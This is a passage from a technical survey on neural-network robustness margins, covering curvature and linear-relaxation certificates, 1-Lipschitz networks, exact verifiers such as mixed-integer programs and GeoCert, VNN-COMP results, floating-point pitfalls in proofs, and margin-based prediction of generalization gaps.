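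Minimizing the expression is easy when it is convex, because any local minimum is then the global one. The first term has curvature 1 in every direction, so the sum is convex as long as η times the curvature of f never falls below −1. A proven limit on the curvature of f therefore gives a range of η over which the sum is convex. Singla and Feizi search this range for the η with the highest minimum. If a minimizing point lies on the boundary, its distance from the input equals the lower bound, so the bound is exact.

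On the ellipse, the curvature of f is between 1/2 and 2, and the expression is convex for η ≥ −1/2. At η = −1/2 its minimum is 1/3, so the margin is at least √(2/3), which is its true value. The two nearest boundary points also have a Lagrange multiplier of −1/2. The farther critical points have multipliers of −1 and −3, which are outside the range η ≥ −1/2.

The method is exact whenever the nearest point's multiplier is in the safe range. This multiplier's size is the margin divided by the gradient's length at the nearest point. With a limit K on the curvature in both directions, the condition is therefore that the margin times K is at most that gradient length. Reducing K makes more inputs satisfy this condition.

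Singla and Feizi reduced it by adding their curvature limit to the training loss as a penalty. They counted the MNIST test images for which the method found a provably nearest boundary point, using sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per layer:

| Layers | Exact, ordinary training | Exact, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
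| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

These results are for the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. The boundary with another class could be nearer, so the exact distance to this one is only an upper bound on the margin until one has checked the other classes. The shares also fall with depth, partly because the curvature limit multiplies the norms of successive weight matrices and becomes loose. Computing the limit only near the input raised the average certificate of an ordinary two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58, but a simple version of this idea brought no significant improvement for deeper networks.

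### A certificate from one linear region

A ReLU network has no useful curvature, but within a linear region its score is exactly affine. The remaining task is to find how far the region extends. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, calculate this from the hidden units. Let z be the number that a unit receives before its ReLU. Inside the region z is affine, so the linear formula gives the distance to the hyperplane on which the unit switches:

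|z| / ‖∇z‖_q.

The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the region's nearest face. The score is affine within that radius, so no boundary point there can be closer than the one-gradient estimate. The margin is therefore at least the smaller of the face distance and the estimate. If the estimate is smaller, it is the exact margin.

For f = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) at (0.2, 0.2), the inputs to both hidden units are 0.2 and have gradients of length 1, so the nearest face is 0.2 away. The certificate is therefore 0.2, less than half the margin of 0.424. At (0.45, 0.45), the estimate of 0.071 is smaller than the face distance of 0.45, which proves that the estimate is exact.

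Checking neighbouring regions can improve the bound, and in this small network it gives the exact margin. In a deep network, the ball can reach far too many regions to check.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use the same face distance to find where a network's gradient is constant. Calculating this distance requires the gradient of every hidden unit. They fix which units are active, which makes the network linear, so they don't have to run backpropagation once per unit. They then run the linear network on one test vector per input coordinate and on a vector of zeros. Subtracting the outputs for the zero vector from those for each test vector gives the gradients.

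On an ordinary four-layer MNIST network, the median face distance in the 2-norm was about 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 test images was 0.0091. Every test image was in a different linear region. For comparison, the long optimization of Brau and colleagues found an average distance of 1.33 to the decision boundary on another MNIST network. A training penalty that enlarges the regions raised the median face distance to 0.0092 without lowering accuracy, and to 0.030 while lowering accuracy by one percentage point. Even 0.030 is a small part of a typical margin.

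Croce and colleagues train networks to increase both the face distance and the one-gradient estimate. The share of test images with a provably exact 2-norm margin then depends strongly on the data and the architecture:

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | Special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs | ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
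| Fashion-MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| MNIST | one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Traffic signs | convolutional | 0% | 0% |

### Linear relaxation

A certificate that covers many regions at once needs a way to handle units that may switch within the ball. Linear relaxation encloses each such unit between two straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z stays between l and u throughout the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU has no effect there, and if u ≤ 0, its output is zero. If l is negative and u is positive, then

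αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval. Fast-Lin, a method from the paper in which Weng and colleagues proved the Set Cover result, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, by Huan Zhang and colleagues, can choose the lower line separately for each unit and also covers other activations, such as the sigmoid, with suitable pairs of lines.

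At (0.2, 0.2) in the two-unit network, take a ball of radius r above 0.2. Each unit's input is then between 0.2 − r and 0.2 + r. Both units have negative output weights, so a lower bound on f requires the upper line for each. The result is a linear function of x and y that lies below f throughout the ball, and its lowest value there is

1 − (0.2 + r)(2 + √2)/2.

This is zero at r = 0.386, so the relaxation certifies a radius nearly twice as large as a single region does. At one input in the table, the one-gradient estimate is 0.6, which is too large.

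| Bound | At (0.2, 0.2) | At (−0.1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear region | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.386 | 0.414 |
| Score divided by the global Lipschitz constant | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| Margin | 0.424 | 0.495 |

The Lipschitz bound is the best of the three here because the network is so small that its constant, √2, is easy to compute.

Both the relaxation and the one-gradient estimate replace the network with a linear function, but only the relaxation proves that this function lies below the lead. The estimate uses the tangent, which is certain to match the lead only at the input. For the ellipse, the lead is 1 − x²/4 − y² and its tangent at (1,0) is 0.75 − (x − 1)/2. The tangent lies above the lead everywhere else, so it reaches zero too late, at a distance of 1.5. Relaxing the two squaring units over a ball of radius r gives

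0.75 − (x − 1)/2 − 1.25r²,

which has the same slope but starts lower. It stays below the lead throughout the ball and certifies a radius of 0.6. Considering both units together on the round ball would replace 1.25r² with r² and certify 0.651, the same as the curvature bound.

For a network with several hidden layers, the method works backwards from the output:

1. Write the lead as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
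2. Replace each unit by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if the weight is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs that cannot exceed the lead.
3. Express those inputs as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and repeat until only the network's input remains.
4. Find the lowest value in the ball, which is the value at the centre minus r times the dual norm of the coefficients.

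The lines require limits l and u for every unit. The program finds them by applying the same procedure to each unit as if it were the output, starting with the first layer. These limits depend on the radius r, so the program recomputes them as it searches for the largest radius at which the lowest value is still positive. Wider limits in an early layer loosen the lines in every later layer, so the certificates tend to weaken with depth and radius.

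Singla and Feizi compared their curvature method with CROWN on sigmoid networks. The table gives the average certified radius in the 2-norm for 150 correctly classified MNIST images, again against the second-highest-scoring class.

| Layers | Ordinary training: curvature | Ordinary training: CROWN | Curvature penalty: curvature | Curvature penalty: CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
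| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

With ordinary training, the curvature certificate falls almost to zero at four layers, while CROWN's shrinks slowly with depth. When the penalty is added to training, the curvature certificate becomes the larger of the two for the deeper networks. This comparison favours the curvature method, because the penalty reduces the quantity that its certificate depends on.

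### What training does to the certificates

Croce and colleagues checked whether increasing the one-gradient estimate alone is enough to obtain good certificates. They trained some networks to increase only the estimate and others to increase the face distance as well. They then computed lower bounds with a linear relaxation by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter and upper bounds with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The averages, in the 2-norm, were:

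| Data and hidden layers | Estimate only: lower | Estimate only: upper | Both distances: lower | Both distances: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.20 | 1.62 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.31 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

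The lower bounds rose in every case, while the upper bounds rose in some cases and fell in others. When the faces are farther from the data, fewer units can switch within the ball, and a unit that cannot switch needs no relaxation. On the traffic-sign images whose margins Croce and colleagues knew exactly, the true margins were less than 1% above the relaxation's lower bounds, and on the corresponding Fashion-MNIST images they were about 7% above. These cases are favourable because each margin fits inside one linear region, where no unit switches.

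Networks can resist attacks without being certifiable. Croce and colleagues tested convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a max-norm radius of 2/255. They counted an image as certified if either the relaxation or an exact solver with a 120-second limit succeeded.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
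| Both distances, plus adversarial examples | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation as the loss | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |

For the second network, neither the attacks nor the proof succeeded on 36% of the images. Training for provability nearly eliminates such cases but lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points.

### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

A better choice of lines can improve a certificate, but the improvement is limited. The tightest convex description of a single ReLU is the triangle between its upper line and the ReLU itself. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that existing methods based on linear programs all fit into one framework of such unit-by-unit relaxations. They then solved the best relaxation in the framework exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. They called the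 result a barrier for the whole family of methods, because even the best relaxation did not substantially narrow the gap between the existing certificates and the results of attacks.

A small example shows how the loss arises. The score 0.4 − ReLU(z) + ReLU(z) is always 0.4, so its margin is infinite. A program that relaxes the two units separately ignores that their outputs are always equal. For z between −r and r, the triangle allows any output from 0 to r/2 at z = 0. The first unit can therefore take the value r/2 while the second takes 0, which gives a score of 0.4 − r/2. As a result, the program can certify a radius of at most 0.8, whichever lines it uses. Constraints that involve both units together would remove the error, but the number of possible groups of units grows quickly. Splitting the problem into cases, as the solver of Katz and colleagues does, is another remedy, but it may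 take exponential time.

Semidefinite relaxation is another method. The equation y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) ≤ 0. The method collects all the products of the variables, such as y² and yz, into a matrix. When these products come from actual values of the variables, the matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the outer product of a vector with itself. Dropping the rank requirement but keeping the matrix positive semidefinite leaves a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The matrix captures relations between units that are lost when lines bound each unit separately, but it also makes the computation much larger.

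*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies when the semidefinite relaxation is exact. Its proofs are for a modified problem, finding the smallest input change that brings the last hidden layer's outputs within a distance ρ of a chosen target. The relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions, such as when ρ is small enough compared with the target's entries, but it is usually loose for several hidden layers.

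The margin problem is the limit of this modified problem as ρ and the target both go to infinity, but the condition on ρ eventually fails as they grow. For a finite ρ, an exact solution gives an input with a different label, and so an upper bound on the margin. The theorem therefore does not show that semidefinite certificates of the margin are exact, even for one hidden layer. They are still valid lower bounds, and Zhang reports that in earlier experiments they were much less conservative than bounds from linear programs.

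### Networks whose output is a certificate

A network can also be designed so that its certificate requires no analysis of the finished network. A network is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so is the whole network, because the layers' Lipschitz bounds multiply to 1. For two classes and a single score f, the margin is then at least |f|. With a separate score for each class, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the input in the 2-norm, so the margin is at least the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. The certificate takes one run of the network to compute and, unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing, applies to the network itself.

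Entesari and colleagues list several ways to build 1-Lipschitz layers. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the weights so that no linear layer can lengthen a vector. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL) are residual layers, which add a correction to their own input, and satisfy a matrix condition that keeps the sum 1-Lipschitz. These designs avoid the main weakness of the global constant in an ordinary network, which is that the product of the layers' norms can be far above the true slope.

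The bound is still not the margin. Dividing the two-unit ReLU network by √2 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any label:

| Input | Output | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.424 | 0.495 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.707 | 1.5 |

At the last input, both units are inactive and the score is flat. The certificate allows for the score falling at the maximum rate immediately, but the score actually stays constant over most of the distance.

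Limiting the slope can also cost accuracy, because the network has less freedom to separate similar images. Entesari and colleagues give these 2-norm results for CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy is the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified at the stated radius:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
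| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, ordinary training | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| 1-Lipschitz (SLL) | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| 1-Lipschitz (SLL), curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

The zeros mean that the certificates failed; some images may still have large margins. Gaining certificates lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 19 percentage points but did not lower that of the fully connected network, which was less accurate to begin with. Adding the curvature penalty to the 1-Lipschitz network lowered its clean accuracy by 4 points but raised its certified accuracy at all three radii.

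A 1-Lipschitz score would equal the margin if it fell at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. In 2023, Brau and colleagues proposed unit-gradient networks, whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, to approximate what they call a signed distance classifier. The output of such a classifier is the exact distance to the boundary, with a sign that indicates the class.

The words "almost everywhere" are necessary because a score whose gradient is continuous and has length 1 at every point must be linear, which would make the classifier linear too. Following the gradient raises the score by exactly the length of the path, but a 1-Lipschitz score cannot rise by more than the straight-line distance between the path's ends, so the path must be straight. Every point therefore lies on an infinite line along which the score rises at rate 1. For any other point, the Lipschitz bounds from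 increasingly distant points in both directions along one such line leave only one possible score, which is given by a linear formula.

A useful unit-gradient network must therefore have kinks, which come from activations such as the absolute value. The true distance to the ellipse also has a kink, on the x-axis between −1.5 and 1.5, where two boundary points are equally near. But kinks can also occur in the wrong places. The score 1 − |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and its absolute value is the distance to the nearest boundary point, x = 1 or x = −1. The score |x| + 1 has the same slopes but is never zero, so the margin is infinite, although the output at x = 0 is only 1. The absolute value of a unit-gradient network's output is always a lower bound on the margin, but it equals the margin only if it falls at rate 1 along some straight path from the input to the boundary.

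## Exact margins on small networks and the measured errors of estimates

Measuring the error of a bound from a search or a certificate requires knowing the exact margin. Exact solvers can compute it for small ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-hard and the time needed can grow exponentially with network size.

### Each ReLU as a binary choice

A mixed-integer program minimizes a quantity subject to constraints, with some of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write a ReLU network in this form. Suppose a unit receives z, which provably stays between a negative number l and a positive number u, and outputs y. A binary variable a records whether the unit is active:

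y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a = 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In both cases, y = ReLU(z). Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle of the linear relaxations.

The solver then looks for the smallest change to the input that satisfies these constraints and makes a rival class score at least as high as the predicted one. For f(x,y) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) at (−0.1, 0.4), the two binary variables have four combinations. One contains no boundary, and the others give distances of 0.495, 0.6 and 1.170, so the margin is the smallest of these, 0.495. Solving the program usually takes longer in the 2-norm because the objective is then quadratic.

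A unit that cannot switch within the permitted ball needs no binary variable, so tight values of l and u save a lot of time. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick, rough limits for each unit, then use slower linear programs only for units whose state is still undecided. On an MNIST network with 4,804 units, checking an image at a fixed radius took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4,598 seconds when they replaced l and u with a single symmetric limit.

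### Splitting into cases

A hundred units that may switch have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of states, but branch and bound avoids trying most of them. To check a given radius, the solver uses a relaxation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's lead. If the bound is not positive, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit active and one with it inactive, and bounds each separately. Once every unit in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the relaxation has no error, so the search always ends given enough time.

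For the two-unit network at (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is 0.424, relaxation alone certifies a radius of 0.386. Larger radii need splits:

| Case | Bound on the lead, radius 0.39 | Bound on the lead, radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −0.007 | −0.058 |
| First unit inactive | 0.410 | 0.380 |
| First unit active | 0.016 | −0.032 |
| First unit active, second inactive | not needed | 0.380 |
| Both units active | not needed | 0.006 |

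One split proves the radius of 0.39, and a second proves 0.42. As the radius approaches the margin, the proof can tolerate less error and typically needs more cases.

### From a fixed radius to the margin

Most verifiers check whether any change of size at most r can alter the label. Repeating the check with different values of r gives the margin by bisection. For the input (−0.1, 0.4), the margin is between 0 and 0.6, because the point (−0.1, 1) lies on the boundary. The verifier finds no change of label within a radius of 0.3 or 0.45, but it finds one within 0.525, so the margin is between 0.45 and 0.525. Ten checks narrow the range to less than 0.001.

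Finding a margin this way takes much more computation than checking one radius. The last few checks are at radii very close to the margin, where the proofs are hardest, and a standard verifier starts each one from scratch. A single check may also be easy even when the margin is too hard to compute. An attack that succeeds at 0.2, or a relaxation that proves the label is constant up to 0.2, settles the check at that radius, but the margin could still be far below 0.2 in the first case or far above it in the second.

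### Growing a ball through the linear regions

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, avoid the repeated questions. Their algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the input's linear region and lists the region's faces by distance from the input. It repeatedly takes the nearest face from the list. If the face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the margin. Otherwise, GeoCert opens the region on the other side and adds its faces. At (−0.1, 0.4) it takes five steps:

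| Nearest face on the list | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0, y ≥ 0 | 0.1 | opens the region with both units active |
| y = 0, x ≤ 0 | 0.4 | opens the region with neither active |
| y = 0, x ≥ 0 | 0.412 | opens the region with only the first active |
| x = 0, y ≤ 0 | 0.412 | nothing new, since both sides are open |
| x + y = 1 | 0.495 | decision boundary, so GeoCert stops |

A straight path to a boundary point crosses only faces that are nearer to the input than that point, so GeoCert would have found any nearer boundary point first. For the same reason, if a user stops the program early, the distance at the last step is a proven lower bound on the margin.

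This version has to search every region that the final ball touches, and there can be many. GeoCert can search fewer by adding to each distance a proven lower bound on the distance remaining to the decision boundary. This bound is the lead divided by an upper bound on the lead's slope. With this change, GeoCert's first lower bound on the margin is the ordinary slope certificate, which it improves as the search continues.

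Computing each distance to a face also requires solving an optimization problem, because a face is only part of a hyperplane. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the distance to the whole hyperplane, which the linear formula gives directly. This distance is never larger than the distance to the face, so if the method finds no boundary hyperplane within the radius, the label is constant there. If it finds one, it checks whether the nearest point on that hyperplane has a different label.

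The method is sound but, unlike GeoCert, cannot always reach an answer. At (2, 0.5), the two-unit network has a score of −1.5, and the line x + y = 1 is 1.061 away. The nearest point on that line is (1.25, −0.25), but the real boundary turns at (1, 0), so (1.25, −0.25) has the same label as (2, 0.5). The margin is 1.118. For a radius of 1.1, the method returns "unknown", although the label cannot change within that radius.

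Fromherz and colleagues compared the methods on 100 inputs per network at a radius of 0.25 in the 2-norm, with a limit of 120 seconds per input. The table gives the number of inputs for which each method determined whether the network's classification could change within that radius.

| Data | Hidden units | Fast projections | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 layers of 20 | 95 | 91 | 67 |
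| MNIST | 6 layers of 20 | 88 | 58 | 0 |
| MNIST | 3 layers of 40 | 60 | 27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 9 layers of 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, special training | 20 layers of 100 | 93 | 50 | 0 |

The last network has 2,000 units but was easier than one with 120, because its training enlarged the linear regions around the data. Difficulty also depends on the norm. In the max-norm at a radius of 0.01, a different verifier that falls back on an exact solver resolved all 100 inputs on every network in the test, including the nine-layer MNIST network.

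### How far attacks are from the margin

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the error of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, and trained a second version on adversarial examples. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran the attack, then used Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, to bisect between zero and the attack's distance until the range was below 0.001.

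| Network and norm | Cases solved, of 90 | Average attack distance | Average exact distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, max-norm | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, 1-norm | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, max-norm | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 1-norm | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues set aside the second row because so few cases finished. They conclude from the other rows that iterative attacks are close to optimal, but the averages include some large errors. In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's estimate, and these errors tended to occur together. For one image of a nine, the exact distances were 21% to 47% shorter, depending on the target label. Gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest point and settled in a worse local minimum. Taking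 random steps before the descent, the usual remedy, helped little, but a small step towards the known solution was enough to correct the error.

The solved cases are also not typical, because the solver finished where the boundary was close. On the ordinary network in the max-norm, the average attack distance was 0.042 for the 38 solved cases and 0.063 for all 90, so it was about 0.078 for the 52 unsolved ones. Nobody knows the attack's error in the unsolved cases, and a search has more room for error over longer distances.

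Exact distances can also test a defence without depending on any attack. In the 35 max-norm cases that the solver finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165. Masked gradients cannot explain this increase, because the distances are exact. However, the distance decreased in 7 of the 35 cases.

Jordan and colleagues found a larger error for the same attack in the 2-norm. The nearest boundary points that GeoCert found for MNIST digits were on average 31.6% closer than those the attack found. This does not conflict with the result of Carlini and colleagues, because the networks and the norm differ, but it shows that an error of about 12% does not hold in general. Both comparisons predate the stronger combinations of attacks that Scionis and colleagues tested.

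### How far certificates are from the margin

Certificates had larger errors than the attack in most of these comparisons. Fast-Lip is a slope bound from the paper by Weng and colleagues that introduced Fast-Lin.

| Source | Hidden units | Norm | Inputs | Certificate | Average share of the exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 70, two classes | max | 128 | Fast-Lip | 71% |
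| Jordan and colleagues | 70, two classes | 2 | 128 | Fast-Lip | 83% |
| Jordan and colleagues | 40, two classes | max | 128 | Fast-Lip | 71% |
| Jordan and colleagues | 40, two classes | 2 | 128 | Fast-Lip | 82% |
| Tjeng and colleagues | 40 and 60, ten classes | max | 100 | best of several | under 50% |

The first four rows describe an easy problem, because the networks only distinguished ones from sevens and a penalty during training kept their weights small. The exact solvers finished, averaging 0.7 to 22 seconds per image. Tjeng and colleagues used ordinary networks that classified all ten digits, and the gap between the certificates and the exact distances grew with depth.

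Almost no exact margins are known for larger networks. Fromherz and colleagues tested Fashion-MNIST networks with 2,000 to 3,000 units, using a version of their method that raises a lower bound until it meets a decision boundary. Running for 60 seconds per input, it found the exact margin for only four inputs. Fast-Lin's certificates were 4% to 15% of the margin for three of them and 0.8% for the fourth. Four inputs are too few to establish an average, but the fourth shows that a certificate can be more than a hundred times smaller than the margin.

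Adding one layer can make exact margins too slow to compute. Jordan and colleagues allowed five minutes per image to compute 2-norm margins for a 60-unit network, and neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished in that time. On the five images they list, the bounds GeoCert had reached were still 3% to 28% higher than Fast-Lip's. They were also higher than the mixed-integer solver's, but those were coarse because the solver tested only radii that doubled each time, such as 1, 2 and 4.

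### Fixed-radius checks on larger networks

Exact solvers can handle much larger networks when the radius is fixed. Tjeng and colleagues checked every test image at a max-norm radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

| Network | Units | Units that may switch, on average | Average time | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with a relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 0% |
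| MNIST, same design, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 3.0% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained with a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained with a relaxation | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s | 0.3% |

The number of units is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. The largest network was easier to check than the smallest because its training had made almost all of its units keep the same state throughout the ball. But the same training left it misclassifying 73% of the unaltered images. Removing small weights can also make a network easier to check. In the 500-unit network, setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's to zero cut the undecided share from 16.5% to 3.2% and raised the test error by only 0.04 percentage points.

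These checks also show how often an attack at a fixed radius fails. On an MNIST network trained for a radius of 0.4, exactly 49.0% of images were misclassified or vulnerable. The estimate from projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps inside the ball, was 39.2%. Most of the images the attack missed had margins just below the radius, so only a small part of the ball around each one had a different label.

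### The state of verification in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. Each problem is a yes-or-no question about a network, with a time limit. Many are about whether a label is constant within a fixed radius, while others concern aircraft advisories, power grids or controllers. The results therefore measure progress in answering fixed questions, not in computing exact margins.

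Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report these totals for the main track, which had 16 sets of problems:

| Verifier | Property proved | Counterexample found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers are converging on this design. The same 16 sets contain 2,709 problems in the 2026 edition. If they were about the same size in 2025, α,β-CROWN left roughly 5% of the problems undecided that year and PyRAT about 23%, because of timeouts, errors or inconclusive answers.

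That rate doesn't measure how well verification works on typical networks, because about 40% of the problems come from one set, in which small networks with 128 hidden units classify sentences from 30 numbers. The organizers of some image sets also removed cases in advance. For two sets of residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, they dropped images that a basic relaxation could certify, which makes the sets harder. For a set of small vision transformers, they also dropped images on which an attack succeeded. The time limit for all three sets was 100 seconds per problem.

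*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a larger contest held in July 2026, with 13 verifiers, 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, an ImageNet classifier called VGG-16, accounted for only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second; its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry that ran one attack and one relaxation, without splitting into cases, came ninth.

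### When rounding breaks a proof

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x, applies a ReLU, subtracts 16,777,216 and then subtracts 0.5. For positive x, the exact score is x − 0.5, so the margin at x = 2 is 1.5, and a proof over real numbers can certify that radius. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so the computed score at x = 1 is −0.5 and the label changes at a distance of 1, inside the certified radius.

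Ordinary networks have much smaller rounding errors, but these can still matter close to the boundary. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit them systematically. They searched for inputs that a complete verifier only just certified, and found adversarial examples within the certified radius. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Bisection carries the same risk because it tests radii closer and closer to the margin.

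The organizers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples changed the output on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Under the looser rule, the scores of 51 proofs by four of the verifiers changed from correct to incorrect. Those proofs were not necessarily wrong, because a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be valid, as Ladner and colleagues explain.

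The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly and specify which software computes the output. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still depend on the software and hardware.

A verifier can prevent such failures by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the true value always lies between them, and by allowing for rounding in the network itself. Jia and Rinard concluded that a reliable verifier must account for rounding in both the verifier and the network. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate, simpler program to check, which Kaulen and colleagues list as a long-term goal for the competition.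 This check catches errors in the verifier, but the certificate applies to the network as it runs only if the proof also accounts for the network's rounding.

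## What estimated margins predict across trained networks

Some uses of the margin require only a ranking, such as predicting which of several networks will do best on new data, or finding which images an attacker could most easily get a network to mislabel. An estimate that is always twice the true margin ranks inputs and networks correctly, even though it can't certify robustness. Studies of many networks test whether estimates without a guarantee are accurate enough for these uses.

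### Predicting the drop in accuracy on new data

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, uses one-gradient estimates to predict the generalization gap, which is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. The procedure for each network is:

1. Estimate the distance from each correctly classified training image to the boundary with the highest-scoring rival class. Do this at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.
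2. Divide each layer's distances by the square root of the total variance of its activations. Multiplying the activations by ten multiplies both numbers by ten, so the ratio stays the same.
3. Summarize each layer's distances by five numbers: the three quartiles, and the lowest and highest values that are not outliers.
4. Take the logarithms of the resulting 20 numbers and use them in a linear regression to predict the gap.

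Jiang and colleagues trained 216 convolutional and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. They varied the width, the penalty on large weights, the data augmentation and other settings. The table gives R² for networks held out of the regression. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average gap.

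| Version of the regression | CIFAR-10, convolutional | CIFAR-10, residual | CIFAR-100, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 numbers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without dividing by the variance | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

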